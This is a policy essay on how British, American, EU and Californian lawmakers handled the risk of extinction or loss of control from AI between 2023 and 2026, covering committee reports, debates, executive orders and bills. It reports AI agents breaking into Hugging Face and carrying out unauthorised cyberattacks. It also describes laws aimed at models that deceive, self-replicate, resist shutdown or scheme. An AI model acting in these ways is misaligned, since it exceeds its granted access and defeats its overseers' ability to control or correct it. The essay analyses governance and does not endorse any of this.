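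The only percentage in the seven paragraphs was a 10 percent chance of human-level intelligence by 2035, which the committee attributed to some surveys. The committee concluded that there was a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risks materialising. It considered it almost certain that they would not do so within three years, and "highly likely" that they would not within the next decade.

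The 10 percent is the forecast chance that human-level AI arrives by 2035. To turn it into a chance of extinction, one has to multiply it by the chance that such AI destroys humanity, and the committee gave no figure for that. Using the 2023 AI Impacts survey's 5 percent median for an extremely bad long-run outcome as a substitute gives 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200. That is within the official range for "remote chance", so the committee may have reached a reasonable answer despite omitting this step. But this calculation only counts AI that arrives by 2035. If there is a 90 percent chance that human-level AI comes later or never, most of the danger this century probably lies after 2035, which the forecast does not cover.

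The committee could easily have found an extinction estimate, because it lists in a footnote the Government Office for Science's paper on future risks, which cites the 2022 AI Impacts survey.

The committee's wording causes the same problem as "highly unlikely" did in that paper. If "highly likely" has its yardstick meaning, the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade is 10 to 20 percent, which is at least as high as Hinton's estimate for the same period. The committee cannot have meant that, since it also described the chance of such a catastrophe at any time as remote. It did not say it was using the yardstick, but it used three of the yardstick's phrases, which readers in government would recognise.

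### Was the committee rounding to zero?

The committee used its strongest language in the summary, where it wrote that concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". It still called the likelihood non-zero and gave reasons for setting it aside.

Some of those reasons are good. The inquiry covered language models over three years, and on that narrow question even Russell, the most worried of the witnesses it quoted on existential risk, did not claim that disaster was close. The committee thought the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". Criminals were already using AI to make realistic images of child sexual abuse, and ministers declined to tell the committee whether they were expanding their countermeasures. Ministers have limited time, so it is fair to ask them to deal first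 with crimes that are already happening.

The committee called relying on AI companies' voluntary commitments "naïve" and asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models. Sunak had warned about extinction in October 2023 but had not proposed mandatory tests. Following the committee's advice would probably have prepared the government better for a loss of control over AI than following Sunak's.

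The committee had a reasoned case against treating extinction as an urgent danger in 2024, but not for calling concern about it "exaggerated". Showing that a concern is exaggerated requires stating both how large the risk is and how large the worried people think it is, and the committee's "remote chance" is broad enough to include the AI Impacts median. Its reasons also covered only about the next ten years. For the period after that, it said the government still had a duty to "monitor all eventualities" and hoped that concerns would decline as understanding grew.

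The committee was also inconsistent in how it treated unlikely events. It took the low probability of AI killing billions of people as a reason to focus on other risks. But it also judged catastrophic risks, which it defined as those that could kill more than 1,000 people in the UK, to be "not likely within three years". Because it could not rule these out, it asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of how they might arise "as an immediate priority".

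The committee might reply that it could describe a biological attack or a power grid failure in enough detail for officials to prepare for it. That difference is real but smaller than it seems, because the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, had told the committee that nobody had agreed warning signs for catastrophic risks either. The committee's table of impacts made the inconsistency easier to miss. It stops at "more than 1,000" deaths, and a note puts existential risk in a separate category, so the committee never rated extinction on the same scale as the other dangers.

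### The government's reply in 2024

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, recalled in a letter that ministers' initial comment to the media "did 'not accept' our findings" (Stowell, 2024). The government's formal response, published on 2 May 2024, was friendlier. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, answered all the committee's findings on risk together (Donelan, 2024). She wrote that the government took AI risks, "including those that may be catastrophic", very seriously, and that officials were compiling a register covering everything from bias to catastrophe. The AI Safety Institute would examine loss of control, among other dangers.

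The chapter on risk does not mention existential risk, so Donelan did not say whether she agreed that the concern was exaggerated. Less than seven months earlier, her prime minister had argued that leaders had a duty to act on that concern. Stowell's letter and Donelan's answer of 16 May did not mention existential risk either. They dealt mainly with copyright, competition and research funding, and Donelan assured the committee that the government's strategy was "balanced".

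The government did not reply to Parliament's main criticism of Sunak's argument. Perhaps ministers saw no benefit in defending their concern about the most extreme risk when a committee had just accused them of worrying too much about extreme risks. They did not treat the risk as zero, however, because loss of control stayed on the institute's list of subjects.

### Lord Strasburger's fire insurance

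The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, four months after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government. According to the official record, Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell said "the greatest danger lies in failing to seize the opportunities". Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it finished the report, praised its work but said AI "could pose an extinction risk to humanity". He pointed out that medicine and defence have guard-rails against such risks.

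Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, devoted most of his speech to the danger from AI. He had once asked Geoffrey Hinton what the good news was, and Hinton, after some thought, had answered, "It's a good time to be 76." Strasburger worried more about losing control of AI than about people misusing it.

Strasburger took his argument from Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had said it is worth paying "a substantial premium" to guard against a potentially devastating event, just as people insure their houses against fire. Strasburger added that humanity gets no second chance after an existential disaster, so it "cannot simply hope it does not happen".

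The comparison with insurance is a good answer to the committee. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and they would not cancel the policy because an expert told them that a fire was highly unlikely in the next three years. But an insurer knows roughly how often houses burn down and can set a price, whereas Strasburger could not say what premium would be reasonable. Insurance also pays for a new house after a fire, while he wanted something more like a sprinkler system, which is worth buying only if it puts out fires. He therefore needed to name a measure that would make losing control less likely, and he admitted that he could see no obvious answer.

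He was not entirely fair to the committee either. He complained that it had given existential risk seven paragraphs out of 259, but a paragraph count is a poor measure of how seriously it took the subject. He also joked that three years of safety was little comfort to people who hoped to live longer, and left out the committee's forecast for the next decade.

Strasburger ended by asking what the government was doing, "alone and with others", about the specific risk, "albeit a small one", that people lose control of AI systems and the systems wipe out humanity.

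Lord Vallance, the science minister and a former government chief scientific adviser, replied that experts "hotly debated" the existential threat, according to Hansard. He quoted Yann LeCun, who called the fear "preposterously ridiculous", Hinton, who thought it was time to confront the danger, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose view he presented as balanced. He said the government had a central AI risk function, a team that monitors and assesses AI risks. In the long term, he said, the team's work had to include whether and when "autonomous harm" would emerge, and what impact it would have.

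Vallance took the question seriously, but three quotations are not enough to show how opinion is distributed. Hassabis, whom Vallance placed in the middle, had signed the 2023 extinction statement and so already thought that the risk should be a global priority. "Autonomous harm" is much vaguer than what Strasburger had asked about and could include minor accidents. The only concrete step Vallance cited in direct reply was a team that the previous government had set up to study all kinds of AI risk.

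Earlier in the speech, Vallance had gone further, promising binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models and a legal basis for the AI Safety Institute. But he presented these as a way to build trust in AI and did not mention them again when he answered Strasburger. On mandatory safety testing, he defended the existing voluntary arrangement as "the correct one", so it was unclear what the new requirements would make companies do.

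### Superintelligence in the Lords, January 2026

On 26 January 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. Unlike Strasburger, who had relied on Hinton and Rees, Hunt cited the state's own experts. According to Hansard, he cited the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, on autonomous systems that might evade human control, and quoted a warning from the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) about "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

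The minister, Baroness Lloyd, said that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether it was achievable. She said that the government took the advice from the institute's research "very seriously" and was tracking AI abilities that would test the limits of human control. But she said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI "at the point of use".

Regulating at the point of use makes sense for software that reads medical scans or sorts job applications, because the harm depends on who uses it and for what, but it makes much less sense for loss of control, which can happen before anyone uses the product. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face about six months later did so from inside OpenAI, which was still developing them. By saying "the vast majority", Lloyd allowed for exceptions, but she did not say whether superintelligence would be one.

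The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that, 18 months after the election, the government had published neither its promised AI bill nor a consultation on it. Lloyd answered that ministers "do not speculate on legislation" ahead of future sessions of Parliament.

Baroness Harding, a Conservative, asked for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on human embryology in the 1980s, before many of the techniques existed. Harding had sat on the committee that called concerns about existential risk exaggerated. She now wanted the government to prepare for a technology that might be years away, though she may not have changed her mind about the odds. Lloyd praised the institute's research but did not take up her proposal.

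### "Eleven"

In December 2025, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, was holding an inquiry into AI. On 17 December, it questioned Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania. According to the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne brought up extinction. Someone had sent him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he had never heard of. He called life the most fundamental human right and asked the witnesses to rate their worry about superintelligence from one to ten.

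Yampolskiy rated his concern at 11. Mollick rated his at four or five, but warned the committee, "do not let the five discourage you from listening to the 11s on this". Yampolskiy later calculated that their average was about eight.

A concern score can reflect more than how likely someone thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent might reasonably answer ten because of what is at stake, and someone who puts it at 20 percent might answer five if they believe that nobody can prevent it. Asking for percentages would have shown how far apart the witnesses were, since Yampolskiy has elsewhere put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. Mollick might not have given a useful answer, because he had just said that he had no way of measuring such risks and preferred to plan with scenarios.

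Mollick's most useful evidence was that in 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders gave it 8 percent. These forecasts probably came from the tournament that also produced the estimate of roughly 3 percent for extinction from AI. Two companies' systems won gold in 2025. The miss is a reason to distrust slow timetables for AI, such as the 2035 forecast on which the Lords committee based its reassurance. One miss does not discredit the forecasters, though, because events with a 2.3 percent chance sometimes happen.

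Lord Dholakia asked for two recommendations to pass on to the government. Yampolskiy wanted the government to declare uncontrolled superintelligence a national security threat and ban its development. Mollick suggested a fast-moving advisory body and investment in uses such as tutoring. Lord Alton, who chaired the session, called it "a wake-up call" and was struck by a comparison with the treaty against chemical weapons.

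The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, appeared before the same committee ten weeks later, shortly after an international AI summit in New Delhi. According to *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that international discussion had moved away from "abstract, very long-term questions" and towards "the lived experience of people now", such as child safety and violence against women. He called this "a very helpful shift". He described the summit at Bletchley Park as an "insular, elite conversation" among about 250 people and said that 250,000 had come to the one in India.

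Attendance doesn't show whether a danger is real. Nobody can have lived experience of extinction, so a government that bases its priorities on lived experience will always leave extinction out, however probable it is. Narayan gave no reason to think the probability was low. However, Lord Rook had asked him about international cooperation, not extinction, and Narayan also mentioned a fund for alignment research, so his answer did not clearly treat the probability as zero.

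Baroness Chakrabarti pressed Narayan on whether AI should need approval before release, as medicines do. He thought AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet". Regulators would mostly check after release whether companies had obeyed the law, while the institute worked with developers beforehand. That approach suits harms that a court or a fine can put right. It depends on people surviving to correct the mistake, which is what Strasburger had meant by a second chance.

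### Calls for a law in autumn 2026

The joint committee published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), on 14 September, six days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Its summary bases the case on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, with examples such as faked sexual images and biased profiling of prisoners. Those three rights do not include the right to life, which Swayne had used to introduce the subject of extinction.

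The committee stopped taking evidence well before Coxon resigned, so its report doesn't show how members reacted to him. Some of its proposals would still help against loss of control. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee complained that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, and that companies deal with the AI Security Institute only voluntarily. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), high-risk systems might need approval before release under the committee's plan. A system that discriminates and one that might escape its operators could both fail this check if the law classed them as high-risk.

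The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government did not commit to a bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal basis for the institute, and said it would keep the existing rules under review. Vallance had promised peers that legal basis two years earlier. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had already criticised waiting to see what happens, arguing that in such a fast-moving industry it means noticing the growing risks too late (TRT Haber, *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*).

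That autumn, the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade went further and proposed a regulator that could pause high-risk training and forbid the release of a model, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee also listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including that nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or set risk thresholds. It wanted ministers to decide how much risk society should accept, using evidence from the institute.

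Ministers would then have to state what probability of loss of control they could tolerate, or set a similar limit, and they would need a way to tell whether a model stayed below it. Russell had told the Lords inquiry that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that the developers of language models could not do the same.

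## Laws, orders and institutions

No government covered here has written into law what probability of losing control of AI it would accept. But since 2023, governments have produced a declaration, executive orders and statutes about the most capable AI models. These texts are better evidence than speeches because they are binding, or at least their wording had to be negotiated. They show which dangers the drafters had in mind and when a company must act on them.

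Many of the texts list loss of control alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, and those two threats alone would be reason enough to test AI models. Considering how much of a measure would remain without loss of control therefore helps show how much the measure depends on that concern.

| Measure | Wording on loss of control | What triggers its duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
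| Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Evasion of human control through deception | 10^26 operations in training | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) and Code of Practice (2025) | Loss of control is one of four named risks | 10^25 operations | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Crimes by a model acting with little oversight | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Vetoed |
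| California SB 53 (2025) | A model evading its developer's or user's control | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework (2024) | None | 10^26 operations | Not law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Loss of control and "scheming behavior" | 10^26 operations | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | A model evading control | 10^26 operations, with more duties for richer companies | Pending |
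| Sanders–Casar ban (2026) | Systems that can resist shutdown or overthrow governments | Capabilities | Pending |

Nearly all of these measures set their thresholds by computing power, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is practical because a company knows that number before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. But a duty that starts at 10^26 operations is the same whether the chance of extinction is 25 percent or one in a million.

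### The Bletchley Declaration and the British institute

At the Bletchley summit on 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It describes potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but mentions neither extinction nor a probability. A commenter in the forum thread *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* rated the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not go as far as mentioning an AI takeover.

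The signatories promised to study the risks together and to build policies suited to their own circumstances, so a government could sign without changing anything. But the EU's AI Act, adopted the following year, repeats the declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control in one of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the same summit. Its mission, according to the paper that introduced it, was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI was to test, among other things, whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist attempts to intervene. A chatbot needs none of these abilities to help a terrorist make a virus, so fear of biological and cyber attacks cannot explain these tests. Founding AISI therefore counts as acting on the estimate, as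 Sunak's speech suggested. But AISI was not a regulator and could not require companies to hand over models or stop them from releasing one.

In February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His announcement emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which looked like a retreat from the more extreme risks, but Kyle said the institute's work would not change. That seems to have been true of its work on loss of control over AI. The institute launched a fund for alignment research that summer, and in January 2026 Lord Hunt quoted its warning about loss of control to ministers. Its work on bias, which Sunak had included in its remit, lost priority.

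### Biden's order and what survived it

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before Harris spoke in London. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report the training of very large models and the results of their safety tests. The order gave three examples of what makes such a model dangerous. It could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

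The White House briefings and Harris's speech had left open whether the administration would act on the estimate. The third example shows that it did. Five months after Kirby said that the administration was taking the extinction warning "extremely seriously", the president put loss of control into an order with legal force. However, the clause changed little. The reporting threshold was based on computing power, so the same companies would have reported the same models without it. The government would mainly have lost the results of any tests of whether a model could replicate itself.

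Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office. In the order that replaced it, he objected to barriers to American innovation but did not discuss whether the danger was real, so the revocation was not a reasoned rejection of the estimates.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute, which Harris had announced, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its legal basis is still weak. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* describes a proposal to authorise its work on standards and performance benchmarks.

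The administration dropped loss of control from its stated reasons for testing AI models but kept testing them, so cyber and biological risks are evidently enough to justify an institute of this kind. The fact that the US government tests frontier models is therefore poor evidence that it worries about extinction. The word "demonstrable" is also a poor fit for extinction risk, which could be fully demonstrated only if everyone died.

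### Europe's four risks

The EU AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" extra duties to test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so the definition alone does not show that EU lawmakers considered extinction.

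The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to explain how companies can comply, is much more specific. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This clause makes a practical difference because a developer could otherwise meet the code without checking whether its model resists being switched off.

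The code also calls for signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each risk and to decide in advance what level they would accept. Of the measures in force here, it comes closest to requesting a p(doom). But companies may give the estimate in words instead of numbers, and they set the limits themselves. A developer could call the risk "low" and leave readers unable to tell what that meant, as the Government Office for Science did with "highly unlikely".

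Von der Leyen read the extinction statement to the European Parliament 22 months before the code appeared. Her speech, which looked mainly rhetorical at the time, meets the two-year test because the Commission followed it with a decision that names the danger. The speech may not have caused that decision, since the act required a code anyway and outside experts drafted it.

Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but since August 2025 the duties in the act have applied to every company that sells such models in the EU. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and to restrict or recall a model. It has had those powers for only a few months, too short a time to judge whether it will use them over a risk of losing control.

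### California's veto and the 50-casualty threshold

SB 1047, by California state senator Scott Wiener, was the most demanding American AI bill to reach a governor's desk. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons or cyberattacks. It would also have required them to hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and let the state's attorney general sue them.

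Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings, such as critical decision-making. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

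Newsom rejected the method but did not suggest that the danger was too unlikely to address. His point about size is a good one for biological weapons, and Biden's order had set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data for much the same reason. His point is weaker for loss of control, because that worry is about the most capable models, which have mostly been among the most expensive to train. His point about risky settings and Baroness Lloyd's preference for regulating AI at the point of use share a weakness, which is that a model can escape before anyone uses it.

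A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars in damage. According to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack, the incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

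The law covers extinction without naming it, because extinction would exceed its threshold of 50 casualties. Its duties are the same whether a risk could kill 51 people or eight billion. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law does not specify how probable it must be. A developer whose chief executive publicly puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent would have trouble calling it unforeseeable, but could still argue that none of its current models contributes materially to that risk.

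Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to bring it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in the spring of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the bill as part of an unusually busy few weeks for AI safety policy.

The federal government has been trying to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But that December, Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Industry objects to the cost of following many sets of rules, which would be a fair objection even if everyone accepted the danger that the laws address.

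### Bills in Congress

In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King sent fellow senators a framework for "extreme" AI risks. They proposed federal oversight of the largest models, including a licence before release. The framework listed biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks as dangers, but not loss of control. The licence would be one of the strictest measures in this section, though the senators based it only on concern about misuse.

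Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the incidents the bill targets range from loss of control and "scheming behavior" to attacks by foreign adversaries and damage to civil liberties and competition. Hawley had told the 2023 hearing that his nightmare was a few corporations behaving like governments, and his bill still reflects that fear, among others.

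The programme would collect data on how likely such incidents are for each system, and help Congress judge whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. Todd Young had asked for a similar way of measuring risk after Schumer's forum. If Congress passed the bill, legislators could eventually have an official estimate of the risk.

A House draft went further and put probability into a legal definition. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) calls the handling of catastrophic risk acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. Under such a rule, the benefits of a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people would have to outweigh 8,000 expected deaths. At a 5 percent chance, they would have to outweigh 400 million. The rule would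 also lead to disputes over whose estimate to use, since zero and 20 percent both have defenders.

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, turned part of that draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July 2026. Its main thresholds are fixed amounts of harm. According to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), catastrophic risk means a "foreseeable, material risk" of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in property damage, through much the same three routes as in California. Developers with higher revenue and spending have more duties. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also counts loss of control as a "critical safety incident" even if no one gets hurt. That makes sense because a first escape might be harmless but a later one could cause harm.

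Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). SB 53 contains no such power. Including internal use is important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.

Ted Lieu was one of the few legislators to sign the extinction statement in 2023. Three years later, he and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. This is about as direct a link between the statement and legislation as the record offers.

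In the Senate, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar worked with Ted Cruz on reviving an AI bill from 2023. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a draft that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send in government auditors. Negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". That would depend on how likely the harm was thought to be, since a precaution that is reasonable against a 5 percent risk of extinction might be absurd against a one-in-a-billion risk.

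By 29 September the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) quote Cruz as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He and Klobuchar ruled out committee action before the November elections.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026), a draft from March, is the only bill here that quotes an extinction estimate. Its findings include Geoffrey Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes people out. The bill would halt construction of large data centres until Congress passes laws requiring government approval of AI products before release, so that they do not threaten "the future of humanity".

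The bill would need little change without Hinton's estimate, however. Most of the nine other warnings it lists are about jobs, wealth or surveillance, and construction could not resume until other laws had protected workers, electricity bills and the climate.

Senator Bernie Sanders' public justification for his proposed ban on superintelligence contains no percentage, but the ban makes little sense without a fear of losing control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, justify the ban by citing the summer's incidents and the companies' failure to keep their promises to stop if their technology outran their safeguards. The ban would be permanent, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. Other advanced development would pause until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

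One difficulty is deciding which systems a ban would cover. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If any one of these were enough, a ban on a future technology would also cover some existing products, since OpenAI's agents had already met the second criterion in July 2026. Supporters might welcome that.

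Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would let stricter state laws stand and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, won a seat in the House. Trump will still be able to veto any bill the new Congress passes. In early December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) found no consensus on which ideas should go into a final law.

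### Voluntary arrangements in London and Washington

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. By autumn 2026 the government had not introduced a bill, as peers and MPs repeatedly pointed out. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Without a text, nobody can say whether the law would have explicitly mentioned loss of control of AI. AISI still relies on companies voluntarily giving it access to their models.

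The Trump administration moved towards testing frontier models but kept it voluntary. An order in early June 2026 asked developers to submit their models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Roll Call (2026) calls these "cyber reviews", which suggests that hacking was the main concern.

The same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. This intervention was more drastic than anything SB 53 allows, and it came from an administration that opposed new AI rules. It shows that Washington could stop a model within weeks, but neither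 account gives extinction or loss of control as the reason, so it cannot count as acting on the estimate.

On 14 September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace, Trump wrote that the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world was a "hoax", WLRN reports. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This was more of an argument than he had offered at the airport four days earlier, because he now questioned the people giving the warning. But his argument weakens the claim of a hoax, because industry leaders have little to gain from making up a danger if the rules they want would ruin them.

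On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Associated Press describes the accord as voluntary and largely about measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it leaves room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry. Auditors could look for signs that a model is escaping control, but a company that dislikes their findings can leave the accord without breaking any law. As of early December, no binding rules had replaced it.

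### Action or symbolism?

People who think governments acted can point to how new these texts are. At the start of 2023, no major government had a public institute testing whether AI models could escape their operators' control. Within three years, the UK had one, the EU had made loss of control part of how developers comply with a binding law, and California had addressed loss of control in a statute. Legislators usually regulate a danger after it has killed people, as they did with cars and medicines, but loss of control of AI had killed nobody. Fear of terrorists explains most of the wording, but not the clauses about models that deceive, copy themselves or resist being switched off.

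The absence of percentages is a weak objection to this view, because statutes rarely contain probabilities, even for dangers that regulators take very seriously. Aviation law requires aircraft to be safe, while technical guidance sets the target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI policy has no such guidance yet, though the European code's request for probability estimates may be the beginning of it.

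The record of which measures survived gives some support to the view that they were symbolic. Newsom vetoed the bill that would have made developers liable for failing to prevent disasters, and Trump revoked the order that required them to report to the federal government. The British bill never appeared, and the Senate talks stalled. The remaining US measures mostly call for companies to publish plans and report accidents, and The Progressive notes that twelve companies had published safety frameworks in 2025 without any law requiring it. Its columnist also complains that companies in California have 15 days to report a catastrophe and that no government body has the power to do anything about it. The complaint about the deadline is slightly unfair, since it falls to 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but the columnist is right about the lack of power, because SB 53 gives nobody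 the authority to switch a model off.

Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat who wants a special committee on AI, said of Congress in November, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

The view that these measures were symbolic fits American federal policy better than European policy. In Washington, the measures that would have cost companies the most failed, and those that passed cost them little. The EU, however, gave itself the power to recall a model from a market of 450 million people, which a government that only wanted to look concerned would be unlikely to do. AISI is also evidence against this view, because it kept working on loss of control after a change of name that it could have used as an excuse to stop.

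### The case for testing first

The best defence of the modest measures is that in 2023 nobody knew enough to write more demanding ones. Estimates of the risk ran from zero to near certainty, and no accepted test could show whether a model was likely to escape control. It is sensible to gather information under such uncertainty before making a decision that is hard to reverse. A testing institute might provide a warning in time if the true risk is 20 percent. If the risk is close to zero, little has been lost, and the same staff can look for cyber and biological dangers. A badly designed licensing scheme, by contrast, could entrench a few large companies and still miss the dangerous models.

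Mark MacCarthy's essay for the Brookings Institution, *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025), makes a related case for putting urgent harms first. He accepted that a misaligned superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, but thought there was "still plenty of time" because AI agents were nowhere near doing research at the level of a human technician. By December 2026, the Associated Press was describing frontier models that write their own internal code and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. His order of priorities might still be defensible, but its main premise no longer held.

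Testing first also works only if the tests improve faster than the models. In a critique of one proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that there is still no agreed method for evaluating loss of control, or even cyber and biological capabilities. This supports those who said in 2023 that rules would be premature, but it is also discouraging, because nearly three years of building capacity had not produced a measurement that a law could use. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

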